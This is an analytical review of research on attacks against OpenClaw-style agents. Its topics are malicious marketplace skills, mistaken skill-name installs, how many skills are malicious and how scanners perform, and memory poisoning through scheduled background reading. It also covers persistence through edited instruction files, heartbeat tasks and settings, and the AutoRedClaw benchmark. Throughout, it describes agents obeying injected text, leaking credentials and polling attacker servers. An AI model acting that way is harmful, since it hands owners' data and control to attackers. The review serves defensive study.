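The tests ran on OpenClaw in a fictional developer's simulated home folder, which contained fake passwords, five software projects and private notes. Each of the 26 skills had two ordinary-sounding requests to trigger it. Six models each received all 52 requests, for a total of 312 runs.

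The attacks succeeded in 16.0% to 64.2% of cases, and the agents carried out most of the harmful actions without the user's confirmation. DeepSeek V3.2 was the most vulnerable model and Gemini 3.1 Pro the most resistant. Claude Opus 4.6 also did well, failing only when the guidance led it to recommend malicious packages. Existing scanners missed nearly all the malicious skills.

These rates are hard to interpret because they count both an advert in a weather report and a stolen password as successes. The definition of theft is also broad. In one case, the user asked for help moving to a new computer, and the agent packed login keys and cloud credentials into an archive. Liu and colleagues call this complete credential theft, but they don't describe the archive leaving the machine, and someone moving to a new computer may well want their keys copied.

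The comparison without malicious guidance was also limited, because Liu and colleagues ran it on only one model, DeepSeek-V3. That model still produced outcomes they counted as harmful in 50% of tests on lasting system changes, 22% of those on data leaks and 12% of those on disruption, so the guidance can't explain every successful attack. The study is good evidence that a skill can change the meaning of a routine request, but weaker evidence of how often this would cause serious harm, especially with the newer models of late 2026.

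### HalluSquatting

A careful owner who decides to install only one well-known skill may still get a different one. Spira, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026) that agents often get a skill's name wrong, and that an attacker can predict the wrong name and register it first. They call this adversarial HalluSquatting. Older look-alike attacks depend on a person mistyping a name, but this one can work even when the person types it correctly.

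The problem arises because each skill on ClawHub has a display name for people and a separate identifier for software. When the owner asks for a skill by its display name, the agent has to work out the identifier, and sometimes it drops a word. For example, agents asked to install "skill vetter", a tool that checks whether skills are safe, looked for "vetter" instead of "skill-vetter". Spira and colleagues think this happens because ClawHub's installation guide uses the word "skill" so often that the model treats it as filler.

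In other cases, a skill's identifier is hard to guess from its display name. The skill displayed as "Google Calendar", for example, had the identifier "gcalcli-calendar". The agent instead made up a plausible identifier that nobody had registered.

| What Spira and colleagues varied | Installation attempts | Attempts that went to an unregistered name |
|---|---|---|
| Four models, all asked for "skill vetter" | 40 | 38 |
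| 14 skills, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 140 | 127 |
| Three assistants, three skills each | 90 | 85 |

In the first test, no model installed the right skill. Two attempts went to an existing skill with a similar name. "Skill vetter" was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 212,000 installations, so an attacker could have reached many people by registering a single wrong name.

Spira and colleagues picked the 14 skills because their names looked likely to cause mistakes, so the error rate of 127 out of 140, or 90.7%, doesn't apply to ClawHub as a whole. Most of the 14 caused mistakes almost every time, but a skill whose two names match would presumably cause far fewer.

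The researchers also tested what a malicious skill could do once installed. For safety, they ran the harmful versions only on their own machine, and the copies they published on ClawHub behaved like the real skills. Every combination of assistant and model they tested sent the conversation to the researchers' server in all ten runs. A hidden script that handed over control of the terminal succeeded in 44 of 50 runs. All six failures involved GPT-5.4, the only model that fully inspected the script first and sometimes refused to run it.

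Coding assistants make a similar mistake with repositories, the project folders that programmers share on GitHub. A repository's address includes its owner's username, which people often leave out. Spira and colleagues asked six models for the command to download each of 15 projects, repeating each request 100 times per model. The models got the address wrong 92.4% of the time for projects from 2025, but 0.9% of the time for famous older ones. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the model invented a username that anyone could register.

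In tests with the coding tool Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were right when the model had first looked the name up on the web, and 99.1% were wrong when it hadn't. Search is less dependable on ClawHub. Three skills with Chinese documentation didn't appear in the top ten results for an English request, and an attacker could write an English description designed to rank above them. If owners give the agent the full identifier, including the publisher's name, it doesn't have to guess.

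ClawHub replied that registering a name isn't enough for an attack, because the marketplace scans skills and blocks malicious ones. The study didn't involve publishing a harmful skill, so it couldn't test this claim. However, the skills in Unit 42's report had stayed available despite those checks. ClawHub said it was considering reserving risky names and making agents confirm a skill's details before installing it.

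OpenClaw closed the report as out of scope. Its security policy treats installing a skill as a decision to trust it, so anything the skill does afterwards is not a flaw in OpenClaw. That makes sense when the owner picks a bad skill, but here the owner chose a good one and the agent installed another. Anthropic and OpenAI also ruled the problem outside their bug-reporting programmes. GitHub and Cursor did the same for the problem with repositories.

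### Old attacks in a new setting

Most real malicious skills are less inventive than the ones researchers build. Guo and colleagues examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. In 607 of them (86.3%), the attacker used a false prerequisite, as in the Yahoo Finance skill. Two accounts published 569 of the 703. About a third of the skills targeted cryptocurrency, and most of those came from a single account.

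Guo and colleagues conclude that most of these attacks are ordinary supply-chain abuse, in which attackers reach victims through software the victims install from others. For example, a skill called "math-calculator" contained the same code for taking control of a computer as an older malicious package on PyPI, with only the attacker's address changed. The false prerequisite resembles a phishing email that asks someone to install an urgent update, but the reader may be an agent.

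Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) mainly targeted the agent's own instructions and goals, which ordinary packages don't have. One replaced the purpose in the agent's standing prompt with loyalty to the skill author's project and told the agent to collect other agents' prompts. Another began its instructions with a supposed system override. This skill limited the agent to one fixed reply, banned explanations and told it to act only by running commands, so the owner would have learned little about what the agent was doing.

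The sample probably makes new kinds of attack look rarer than they are. Guo and colleagues started from skills that security companies had already exposed, then looked for more by the same publishers and on similar topics. This method easily finds large, repetitive campaigns, but it would be much less likely to find a skill like those in *Trojan's Whisper*, which are written to look harmless to a reviewer. Counting skills also gives a lot of weight to one person who uploads hundreds of copies.

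Owners could still have kept out most of the malicious skills in the sample by refusing any skill that requires a separate download or a pasted command. That rule would not have stopped money-radar, which needed only a list of links, or a skill that quietly led the agent to treat a project's history as safe to delete.

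## How common malicious skills are and how well scanners find them

Published estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from less than 0.1% to almost 12%. The studies covered different marketplaces in different months, with different definitions of "malicious" and different standards of proof.

### What the studies counted

Three audits covered the skill marketplace ClawHub in early 2026. Koi checked every skill available at the time. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk, 2026) scanned a historical copy of ClawHub and confirmed some of the flagged skills by hand. *ClawdPwned*, an audit for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, judged skills against a list of language-model risks from the software-security non-profit OWASP.

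Three other studies examined much larger collections. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, took a January snapshot of two sites that index skills from GitHub, mainly for coding agents such as Claude Code. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, ran a detector of the same name on seven marketplaces. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, scanned three marketplaces.

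| Study | Where | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, February 16 | ClawHub | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub | 2,556 | 49 "likely" | 1.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven marketplaces | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | Two GitHub indexes | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
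| Etteib and colleagues | Three marketplaces | 134,934 | 131 | 0.10% |

Of the 131 skills in the last row, 82 (0.06% of all skills scanned) were "hidden", meaning they were presented as ordinary tools. The purpose of the other 49 was obvious, for example from the word "stealer" in the title.

Koi found such a high share of malicious skills because its first audit coincided with ClawHavoc, and ClawHub was still small enough for one campaign to make up a tenth of its skills. Snyk's copy dates from February 3, so it probably contained many of the same skills. Snyk's count is low partly because the team didn't have time to review everything its scanner had flagged.

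The share of skills confirmed as malicious varies by marketplace, even when the method stays the same. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 malicious skills among 37,858 from ClawHub (0.61%), but only 170 among about 127,000 from the other six marketplaces (0.13%). The share also varies with the method. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 malicious skills among 30,228 from ClawHub (0.16%), but they concentrated on harmful instructions, left out most attacks in code, and set their detector to flag skills only at very high confidence.

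Copies inflate some of the counts. Wang and colleagues recovered 597 known malicious skills from ClawHub's archive, but only 100 remained after they removed exact duplicates. In the January snapshot, one publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills from a single template.

How "malicious" is defined can change the result even more. Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills, but its scanner found at least one "critical" problem in 534, or 13.4% of the total. A critical flag can mean a download from an unfamiliar source, which may be harmless. Snyk sells security scanning, so it benefits from the larger number, though its report gives both. *ClawdPwned* is harder to interpret. It attributes one type of attack to 92.4% of malicious skills, but no whole number out of 49 gives that figure, so its percentages seem to describe some other group.

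Some figures also combine counts from different dates. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) repeats a statement by the technology company Cisco that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. That share would be right if ClawHub had about 4,000 skills, as it did at the start of February. By the time Koi had found 824 malicious skills, ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills in total, so the share was closer to 8%.

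### How much proof a count requires

Liu and colleagues used the strictest test. They first used pattern rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills from the 98,380. They then ran each one in a sandbox with fake passwords and watched what it did. In the sandbox, 762 skills did something suspicious, and two reviewers independently confirmed 157 as malicious.

Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer would have looked harmless. The researchers therefore rechecked a sample of 413 skills that they had not confirmed as malicious. They judged 1.9% to be missed attacks, while 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired in time. Scaled up to all the unconfirmed candidates, that is about 80 more attacks and about 3,850 skills with dormant triggers. Counting the dormant ones as malicious would raise the estimated share of malicious skills from 0.16% to about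 4%, although a trigger that never fired is weak evidence of an attack.

The result may also be hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues could retrieve only 57 of the 157 skills, and when they ran the published detection software on those 57, it detected six.

Confirmed malicious skills make up well below 1% of the large collections, though the true share is probably higher. An owner's risk also depends on which skills they install, and someone looking for a cryptocurrency tool faces a higher risk than these averages suggest.

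### What each kind of scanner can see

**Pattern matching** searches a skill's files for suspicious text, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. It takes a fraction of a second, and its results are easy to check. But an attacker can evade it by rewording an instruction or splitting it between files. It can also flag legitimate skills, since many of them download installers.

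**Antivirus engines** look mainly for known malware, so they recognise harmful programs well but are poor at judging text that persuades an agent to download one.

**A language model** can review a skill by comparing what it does with what it is supposed to do. Reading a password file makes sense for a password manager but not for a weather skill. However, the model has to guess what counts as reasonable, and an attacker can write text in the skill to mislead it.

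MalSkills **combines program analysis and reasoning**. Wang and colleagues show why this is needed with a fake troubleshooting skill. Its instructions tell the agent to prepare a diagnostic bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to that bundle, and a script uploads it. Each file looks fairly normal on its own. MalSkills lists the sensitive operations in all the files and traces how data moves between them, which connects the credentials to the upload. It then checks the result against known attack patterns and uses a language model to judge the rest.

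Without the language model's judgement, false alarms in a test with 100 harmless skills rose from 5 to 49. Removing the known attack patterns changed nothing in that test, although Wang and colleagues argue that the patterns save money in large scans.

**Attention-based detection** uses the weights that a language model gives to different parts of a text. Etteib and colleagues reasoned that a planted instruction can work only if it draws the model's attention. Their detector, Locate-and-Judge, splits a skill into short passages, ranks them by how much attention a very small model gives them, and has a larger model judge only the top five. In laboratory tests, the top five included the planted passage in 86% of malicious skills, the same as when passages were ranked by a simple count of suspicious keywords. The top ten included it in 95% of malicious skills with attention ranking and 86% with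 the keyword count.

Scanning all 134,934 skills with Locate-and-Judge cost about $34, compared with an estimated $76 for having the larger model read every skill in full. Both sums are small for a marketplace, so the gain in accuracy matters more. Of the 82 hidden malicious skills, Locate-and-Judge found 68 and full reading found 37. Long, harmless documentation seems to have distracted the model when it read everything. Full reading caught some skills that Locate-and-Judge missed, mostly one-line installers. Both detection rates are probably too high, because the 82 skills exclude any that neither method flagged.

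**Running the skill** shows what it does, including things its files conceal, but not what it would do on another day, on another computer or in response to another request. Guo and colleagues used this method to build MalSkillBench, but didn't include it among the scanners they compared. They had a language model write malicious skills and kept the 3,214 out of 3,757 that passed a check in a sandbox. Attacks in code passed 94.5% of the time, and attacks written only as instructions passed 75.8% of the time. An instruction-only skill also passed if the test agent noticed the attack and refused, so the check confirms that these skills contain an injection, but not that it would work.

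### Results on benchmarks

The finished benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills, including 703 real ones, and 4,000 harmless skills taken from ClawHub's most downloaded. Guo and colleagues tested nine scanners on it, some in more than one mode.

| Scanner | Main method | Caught, all malicious skills | Caught, real ones only | False alarms on 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |
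| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Language model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |

VirusTotal's two results differ so much because most of the real skills deliver malware through a false prerequisite. It caught 99.3% of the real skills that deliver malware but only 9.1% of those that steal credentials directly. When the fake Yahoo Finance skill was new, no engine flagged it. By the time of this test, security companies had published details of the campaign, so the 99.3% probably reflects how well VirusTotal recognises known attacks. The test also favoured VirusTotal on false alarms, of which it raised four, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

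The software company Sentry's scanner, which combines rules with a language model, had the best overall result. It caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 harmless ones. Other scanners did especially poorly on skills that slant an agent's answers. Cisco's caught 32.1% of these and Tencent's 35.8%. Such skills are hard to identify because harmless skills also tell an agent what role to play and how to answer.

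Guo and colleagues also tested scanners for ordinary software packages and detectors for prompt injection, neither of which was built for skills. The package scanners missed malicious instructions. The injection detectors performed poorly because skill files consist of instructions, and one detector flagged all 4,000 harmless skills. Combining the two kinds of tool didn't help, because neither compares a skill's code with its stated purpose.

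In September 2026, Ou and colleagues compared scanners on three benchmarks, and the results varied a lot. SkillWard, an open-source scanner, caught 82.1% of malicious skills on one benchmark, 60.7% on MalSkillBench, and 7.1% on the 157 real skills from the January snapshot. Skill Vetter, a popular ClawHub skill for checking other skills, caught 88.2% of malicious skills on MalSkillBench but flagged 51.1% of the harmless ones.

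Ou and colleagues' own scanner, SkillLite, had the best balance on all three, though it missed 26.3% of the January skills. The comparison probably understates the abilities of some rival scanners, because most of those that use a language model were tested with one small enough to run on a personal computer.

### From benchmark to marketplace

In a test with 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, 95% of the skills that MalSkills flagged were malicious. On the seven marketplaces, it flagged 620 skills, and the researchers confirmed 400 of them (65%) as malicious.

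Locate-and-Judge made no false alarms in its laboratory test, though it caught only 52% of the malicious skills there. For the marketplace scan, Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%. They had reviewed 359 flagged skills:

- 131 were malicious.
- 80 were tools for attacking other systems, which security testers also use.
- 27 were false alarms.
- 121 remained in dispute between the two reviewers.

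The 83% precision figure is based only on the 131 confirmed malicious skills and the 27 false alarms. If the attack tools also count as false alarms, precision falls to 55%. Confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of all the skills the reviewers examined. Leaving out the disputed cases is defensible, but a marketplace would have to decide what to do with them. Two security researchers who could examine each skill in full disagreed on a third of the cases, so a scanner is unlikely to resolve them.

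### Why rare attacks produce many false alarms

Precision falls outside the laboratory largely because malicious skills are rare there. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 10,000 skills are malicious, and that a scanner catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

True alarms: 30 × 0.95 = 28.5

False alarms: 9,970 × 0.01 = 99.7

The scanner raises about 128 alarms, and about 100 of them are false, so its precision is 22% despite its low error rates. If half the skills were malicious, as in many benchmarks, its precision would be 99%.

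The scan is still useful because it reduces the share of malicious skills from one in 333 to about one in 6,600 among those that pass. A marketplace could easily have a person review the 128 flagged skills. Sending the warnings straight to owners would work less well, because most would be wrong and owners would learn to ignore them.

Existing scanners can raise far more false alarms than this imaginary one. Sentry's scanner flagged 23.4% of the harmless skills in MalSkillBench. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 2,300 skills in the same marketplace, which contains 30 malicious ones.

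A scanner's false-alarm rate can be lower on real marketplaces than in a benchmark. MalSkills wrongly flagged 5% of harmless skills in its laboratory test. At that rate, it would have raised about 7,500 false alarms on the seven marketplaces, but it raised 220, a rate of 0.15%. One possible reason is that the harmless skills in the test were popular ones, which may run more commands and handle more passwords than the average skill. As expected, MalSkills's alarms were more often correct on ClawHub (91%), where malicious skills were more common, than on the other marketplaces (46%).

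### ClawHub's present checks

The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* describes the partnership with VirusTotal that OpenClaw announced in February 2026. VirusTotal scans each new skill with several tools, including Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model to analyse what the skill does. ClawHub automatically approves skills that seem harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also has all active skills rescanned daily. Steinberger called the partnership "one layer" of defence. OpenClaw also hired O'Reilly, who had exposed the weak download counter, as a security consultant.

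OpenClaw's draft threat model lists further checks. A publisher's GitHub account must be at least 14 days old, which is a small obstacle because an attacker can create accounts and wait two weeks. A pattern scanner looks for things like stolen credentials and disguised code, and a language model reviews each skill at publication. Users can report skills, and moderators can review them by hand. A 50-megabyte limit on uploads protects ClawHub's servers, but it would not have excluded the skill that Unit 42 found with 22 megabytes of filler.

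OpenClaw admits three gaps:

- New ways of disguising code can get past the pattern scanner.
- The language-model review and VirusTotal work only if whoever runs the marketplace has set up the necessary access keys.
- Once someone installs a skill, no sandbox separates it from the agent's own privileges.

The threat model lists a sandbox for skills among its most urgent recommendations. It also rates VirusTotal's effectiveness as "high when enabled", which is hard to reconcile with the 21.6% on MalSkillBench. The comparison isn't exact, because Guo and colleagues describe their test as a multi-engine scan and ClawHub also uses Code Insight, but the rating still seems too high for anything except known malware.

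Screening has not kept all malicious skills off ClawHub. Wang and colleagues confirmed 230 there, all previously undisclosed, in a study that came out after the VirusTotal partnership began. Researchers can't tell how many malicious skills the screening stopped, because they don't see the uploads that ClawHub blocks.

### What a check at publication misses

A skill can pass every check and become harmful later if it fetches further instructions from a website, much as money-radar fetched its list of products. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of Moltbook's skill, which told agents to check for a new version every few hours and replace their saved instructions with whatever Moltbook's website supplied. They found no attack, but Moltbook's operator could have sent new instructions to its whole user base, which they put at 1.5 million. Daily rescans don't solve this because the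 stored files never change. A scanner could follow the link, but it would see only what the page contained at that moment, and a hostile server could show scanners a harmless version.

Other skills are harmful only when combined with something the scanner doesn't have. A skill may tell the agent to install a second one, and a scanner that examines each skill separately may find nothing wrong with the first. Liu and colleagues found skills that stayed dormant until a particular codeword arrived. The skills in *Trojan's Whisper* did no harm until the owner made an ordinary request.

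Even a legitimate skill can expose the agent to indirect prompt injection if it reads web pages or social media. Snyk found that 17.7% of ClawHub's skills handled such content. Banning them would remove many useful tools.

Remote instructions and code would be easier to restrict. Snyk's scanner found signs of them in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills and in 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. Snyk advises developers to put everything a skill needs in its package and let the marketplace handle updates. Requiring this on ClawHub would inconvenience few publishers, and each change to a skill's own instructions would have to pass a new scan.

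## Scheduled runs, memory and lasting compromise

An agent with no third-party skills can still take in bad information, because it reads outside text while nobody is using it. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An email that seems to come from a colleague recommends a particular version of a program for an upcoming project. The owner never opens the email, but the agent reads it during a heartbeat. Days later, the owner asks the agent to install the program, and the agent picks the version from the email.

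The email contained no order, and the owner has no obvious way to trace the choice back to it.

### Reading while the owner is away

OpenClaw's heartbeats run in the owner's main session by default and send no message when nothing is urgent, so outside text can enter that conversation without the owner noticing.

An ordinary web search protects the owner better than a heartbeat does, because the agent's reply to the owner's question often includes a source that the owner can judge. The agent may repeat a claim from a heartbeat days later as if it were its own knowledge, which Zhang and colleagues call "source laundering". People can similarly forget that a claim came from a poor source and go on believing it.

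MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) found in February that early versions of OpenClaw stored text from web pages, skills and the agent's owner in the same way, with no trust levels and no expiry date. An old note from a stranger's page could therefore influence a decision to delete files or send data.

Zhang and colleagues compared the sources that a heartbeat might check. They judged email and workplace chat the most dangerous for attacks on one chosen person, because messages there seem to come from people the owner knows. Social networks suit an attacker who wants to reach many agents, since one post can stay up until they all check the feed, and owners rarely read the whole feed themselves. These ratings are worst-case judgements, but they explain why the experiment used a social network.

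### The heartbeat study

The researchers tested whether false information could pass from a heartbeat into memory and from there into advice. Running the test on Moltbook, the social network for agents, would have exposed other people's agents to the false posts, so they built a private copy, MissClaw, from Moltbook's open-source code. Each run used a fresh forum so that earlier posts couldn't affect the result.

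The tests used the OpenClaw version of January 24, 2026, with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Five agents had the same tools and differed only in the persona described in SOUL.md: Bold, Cheerful, Curious, Wise or Skeptical. There were nine false posts, three on each subject:

- **Software:** the post recommended a version of a real package that had a known security flaw.
- **Finance:** the post promoted one of two invented cryptocurrency services and left out a serious weakness in it.
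- **Research:** the post cited an invented paper with plausible authors, a journal or conference, and an identifier.

None of the posts contained hidden instructions. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent recommended the bad option without mentioning the risk, or treated the invented paper as real. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

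In the first of three studies, the agent read the post during a heartbeat and then immediately received a related question in the same session. The researchers varied who had written the post and what the comments said. Agreement among the commenters mattered more than the author's status. A single doubtful comment sharply reduced the post's influence even when a forum moderator had written it, while unanimous support made an ordinary user's post persuasive. This helps attackers, because they can create a few fake accounts more easily than they can become moderators.

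With a moderator's post and unanimous comments, the results depended heavily on the persona:

| Persona | Attack success rate, no web search | Attack success rate, web search available |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Cheerful | 58.3% | 52.8% |
| Curious | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Wise | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Skeptical | 16.7% | 11.1% |

The 61% in the paper's summary is the rate for the most gullible persona. The average for all five was 47%. Adding a few lines to the persona file to describe the agent as sceptical cut the rate to less than a third of the average for the other four, though the posts still misled that agent in one case out of six.

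Web search hardly helped. The agent could choose whether to search, and sometimes it didn't, or it searched and still trusted the post. On finance questions, the Bold agent did worse with search (91.7%) than without it (66.7%). These percentages are consistent with 12 answers in each condition, so the difference may be only three answers. Search also couldn't have found reliable information about services the researchers had invented.

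### From the conversation into memory

The second study tested whether a false claim could outlast the conversation. After the heartbeat, the agent did some unrelated tasks. The researchers then asked it, with varying firmness, to save what it had learned, closed the session and asked the question in a new one. The claim could reach the new session only through text in the agent's files.

| Request to save | Saved the false claim | Attack success rate in the new session | The same, with web search |
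|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to note anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| A polite request to save what it learned | 40.0% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| An instruction to save everything important | 64.4% | 42.2% | 22.2% |
| A request to review the session and save useful findings in MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 42.2% |

Without a request, the agents saved none of the false claims. They also gave no misleading answers in the new session, so the errors in the other rows came from the saved claims, not from gaps in the model's knowledge.

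The result of zero may not hold in everyday use. Depending on its settings, OpenClaw can prompt the model to save notes before shortening a long conversation, even if the owner hasn't asked, and a brief test may end before that happens. CoPaw, a related agent, saves memories more readily than OpenClaw.

None of the requests mentioned the false post. An owner might make requests like these at the end of a working day to have the agent save the day's decisions, without knowing that the same conversation includes a forum post.

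Web search was more useful here than in the first study. With the strongest request, it cut the attacks' success rate on finance questions from 73.3% to 20.0%, perhaps because the agents found no trace of the invented services. On software questions it cut the rate only from 80.0% to 60.0%, even though the agents could have found the flaws in public security notices.

The third study was closer to normal browsing. The agent looked through a forum with 20 posts, only one of them false, and the researchers kept adding harmless posts. OpenClaw could also trim older tool results from the context.

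| Request to save | Saved the false claim | Attack success rate in the new session | The same, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 8.9% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 17.8% | 11.1% | 4.4% |
| Instruction to save everything important | 13.3% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Request to review the session and use MEMORY.md | 28.9% | 17.8% | 11.1% |

The agents were again most vulnerable in finance. With the strongest request, they saved 60.0% of the false finance claims, and 33.3% of the runs ended in bad advice.

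The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per row. If so, 17.8% would be eight runs, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. Chance may also explain why the agents saved less after a direct instruction than after a polite request.

The third study is the better guide to an agent that browses a busy feed. The second may be closer to the case of an email addressed to the owner, which would probably get more of the agent's attention than one post among twenty. Both studies used a single small model and a January version of OpenClaw, and the rates could be quite different with the stronger models of late 2026. The posts were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt them to a particular agent.

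The study's most worrying result for defenders is that the attack needed only ordinary false statements, so a filter that looks for instructions to the model would find none in these posts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe the same problem with emails that falsely claim someone's approval.

### Where an attacker's text can stay

A false fact in an agent's memory influences its advice, but an attacker who can get the agent to change its own files or settings may gain much more.

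| Place | What the attacker gains | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A false fact or preference | When the agent loads or searches its notes |
| Standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md and SOUL.md | A rule for the agent's behaviour | In every new session |
| Configuration | Weaker safeguards or a new way in | While the setting lasts, including after a restart |
| Heartbeat checklist or scheduled job | A repeated chance to act | At set times, with no message from anyone |

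On February 3, 2026, McCauley, Schulz and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer showed in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* how one web page could lead to lasting control of an agent. A user asked OpenClaw to summarise a page that contained hidden instructions. The instructions imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses for the model's own reasoning, which made the model more likely to follow them. The agent then ran a command that fetched the researchers' script, and the script added new tasks to HEARTBEAT.md.

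From then on, the agent checked the researchers' server for new orders every half hour and carried them out. Following one of these orders, it sent the researchers the owner's stored access keys. The attack no longer depended on the web page. Starting a new conversation wouldn't have stopped it, because OpenClaw loaded the altered file into each new session.

OpenClaw didn't ask the user to approve the command, which matches MITRE's account of the defaults at the time. The researchers used another injection to change the agent's memory so that it wrote only in capital letters in every session. An owner would notice that at once, but a real attacker would choose a less conspicuous change.

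McCauley and colleagues compare the problem with an old rule in computer security that a program shouldn't be able to rewrite its own instructions while it is running, because an attacker who gains a little influence over it can then make that influence permanent. They recommend putting OpenClaw's standing files out of the agent's reach and asking the owner to approve changes. This is practical for AGENTS.md, which most people seldom need to change. It would be tiresome for daily notes, since an owner who has to approve every note loses much of the benefit of an assistant that remembers things by itself.

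Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes an injection that connects the agent to a chat account the attacker controls. The attacker can then message the agent directly instead of hiding instructions in other content. Zenity's researchers also altered SOUL.md, the agent's persona file, and used scheduled tasks to reinforce the change. If the owner corrected only that file, a remaining task could alter it again.

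Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* covers hijacks of OpenClaw, NanoClaw and Kimi Claw, and also uses the heartbeat to keep control. The attacker's text doesn't have to be in the agent's files. The agent Ash, for example, had saved its "constitution" only as a link to a document that an outsider could edit.

### Changing the settings

OpenClaw gives the model a tool for changing the gateway's settings, with a guard meant to block changes to sensitive ones. Before version 2026.4.23, the guard used a list of forbidden settings that the developers maintained by hand. They added new settings to the program without listing all the sensitive ones, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026).

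An attacker who had steered the model could therefore change how the agent ran commands, where it sent network traffic and which credentials it passed on, and these changes survived a restart. OpenClaw reserved the tool for the owner, but this was weak protection against injection because the attacker's text could be in a page that the agent was reading for the owner.

The developers replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones. The model may now change a few prompt and model settings and the rules for mentions in group chats, and the guard blocks all other changes. This is much safer because any setting the developers forget about is now blocked. The permitted settings still deserve some attention, since a looser mention rule, for example, could make the agent respond to more messages from a group.

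The fix also covers only this one tool. An agent with an unrestricted shell could presumably edit the settings file directly.

### Planting and triggering

A lasting attack works only if the agent stores the attacker's text and then acts on it in a later task. Some earlier tests skipped the storage step by starting with a file that the researchers had already altered.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) measured the two steps separately. The researchers used DeepSeek V4 Pro to invent everyday office tasks, matching attacks, and the files and simulated websites each case needed. In one case, the user asked the agent to compare two vendors' proposals. The page with the second proposal contained an instruction to install an attached skill that would try to steal the user's login details, and the agent installed it.

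The finished benchmark has 150 planting cases and 150 triggering cases, divided equally among AGENTS.md, MEMORY.md, USER.md, SOUL.md and skills. Another 30 cases test ordinary injections that don't involve stored text. In the planting cases, the attacker can't message the agent and can only place text in something the agent will read. This restriction is realistic because an agent has good reason to obey its owner's direct request to edit a file.

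| Agent | Planting succeeded | Triggering succeeded | User's task completed (planting / triggering cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 65.7% | 69.2% | 78.5% / 72.9% |
| Nanobot | 64.2% | 73.5% | 80.2% / 75.7% |
| NemoClaw | 56.2% | 50.9% | 74.0% / 53.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 26.3% | 35.8% | 72.2% / 61.0% |
| SeClaw | 13.0% | 10.5% | 52.8% / 50.2% |
| Codex | 65.0% | 65.0% | 61.7% / 81.7% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 21.7% | 56.7% / 50.0% |

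The first five rows are averages over GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, except that NemoClaw's average leaves out Gemini because the two didn't work together. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran only on GPT-5.4, and Claude Code only on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

NemoClaw's sandbox made only a modest difference, which is unsurprising because the agent's own files are inside it. SeClaw resisted most attacks but completed only about half of its users' tasks. Li and colleagues say ZeroClaw also sacrifices a significant share of task completion. That seems harsh for the planting cases, where it completed 72.2% of tasks compared with OpenClaw's 78.5%.

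The software around the model clearly affects how often these attacks succeed. The tests of Claude Code covered only skills and its main instruction file. On the matching cases with the same model, planting succeeded 46.7% of the time on OpenClaw and 26.7% on Claude Code. Triggering succeeded 80.0% of the time on OpenClaw and 21.7% on Claude Code.

These rates are a poor estimate of an owner's risk because Li and colleagues kept only cases where the attack had already worked on OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's results on OpenClaw are therefore very high, at 81.3% for planting and 90.7% for triggering. Without DeepSeek, OpenClaw's averages fall to 60.5% for planting and 62.0% for triggering.

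Before this selection, when the system had generated 1,500 cases, 20.1% of the planting cases and 46.1% of the triggering cases had passed the checks and succeeded in a trial run. Some of the others were badly constructed, but the gap still suggests that planting text in an agent's files is harder than triggering it later, and that agents tend to trust text already in their files.

The triggering cases start with text that the generator wrote for them, not with what an agent stored in a planting case, so multiplying the two benchmark rates would not give the chance of a complete attack.

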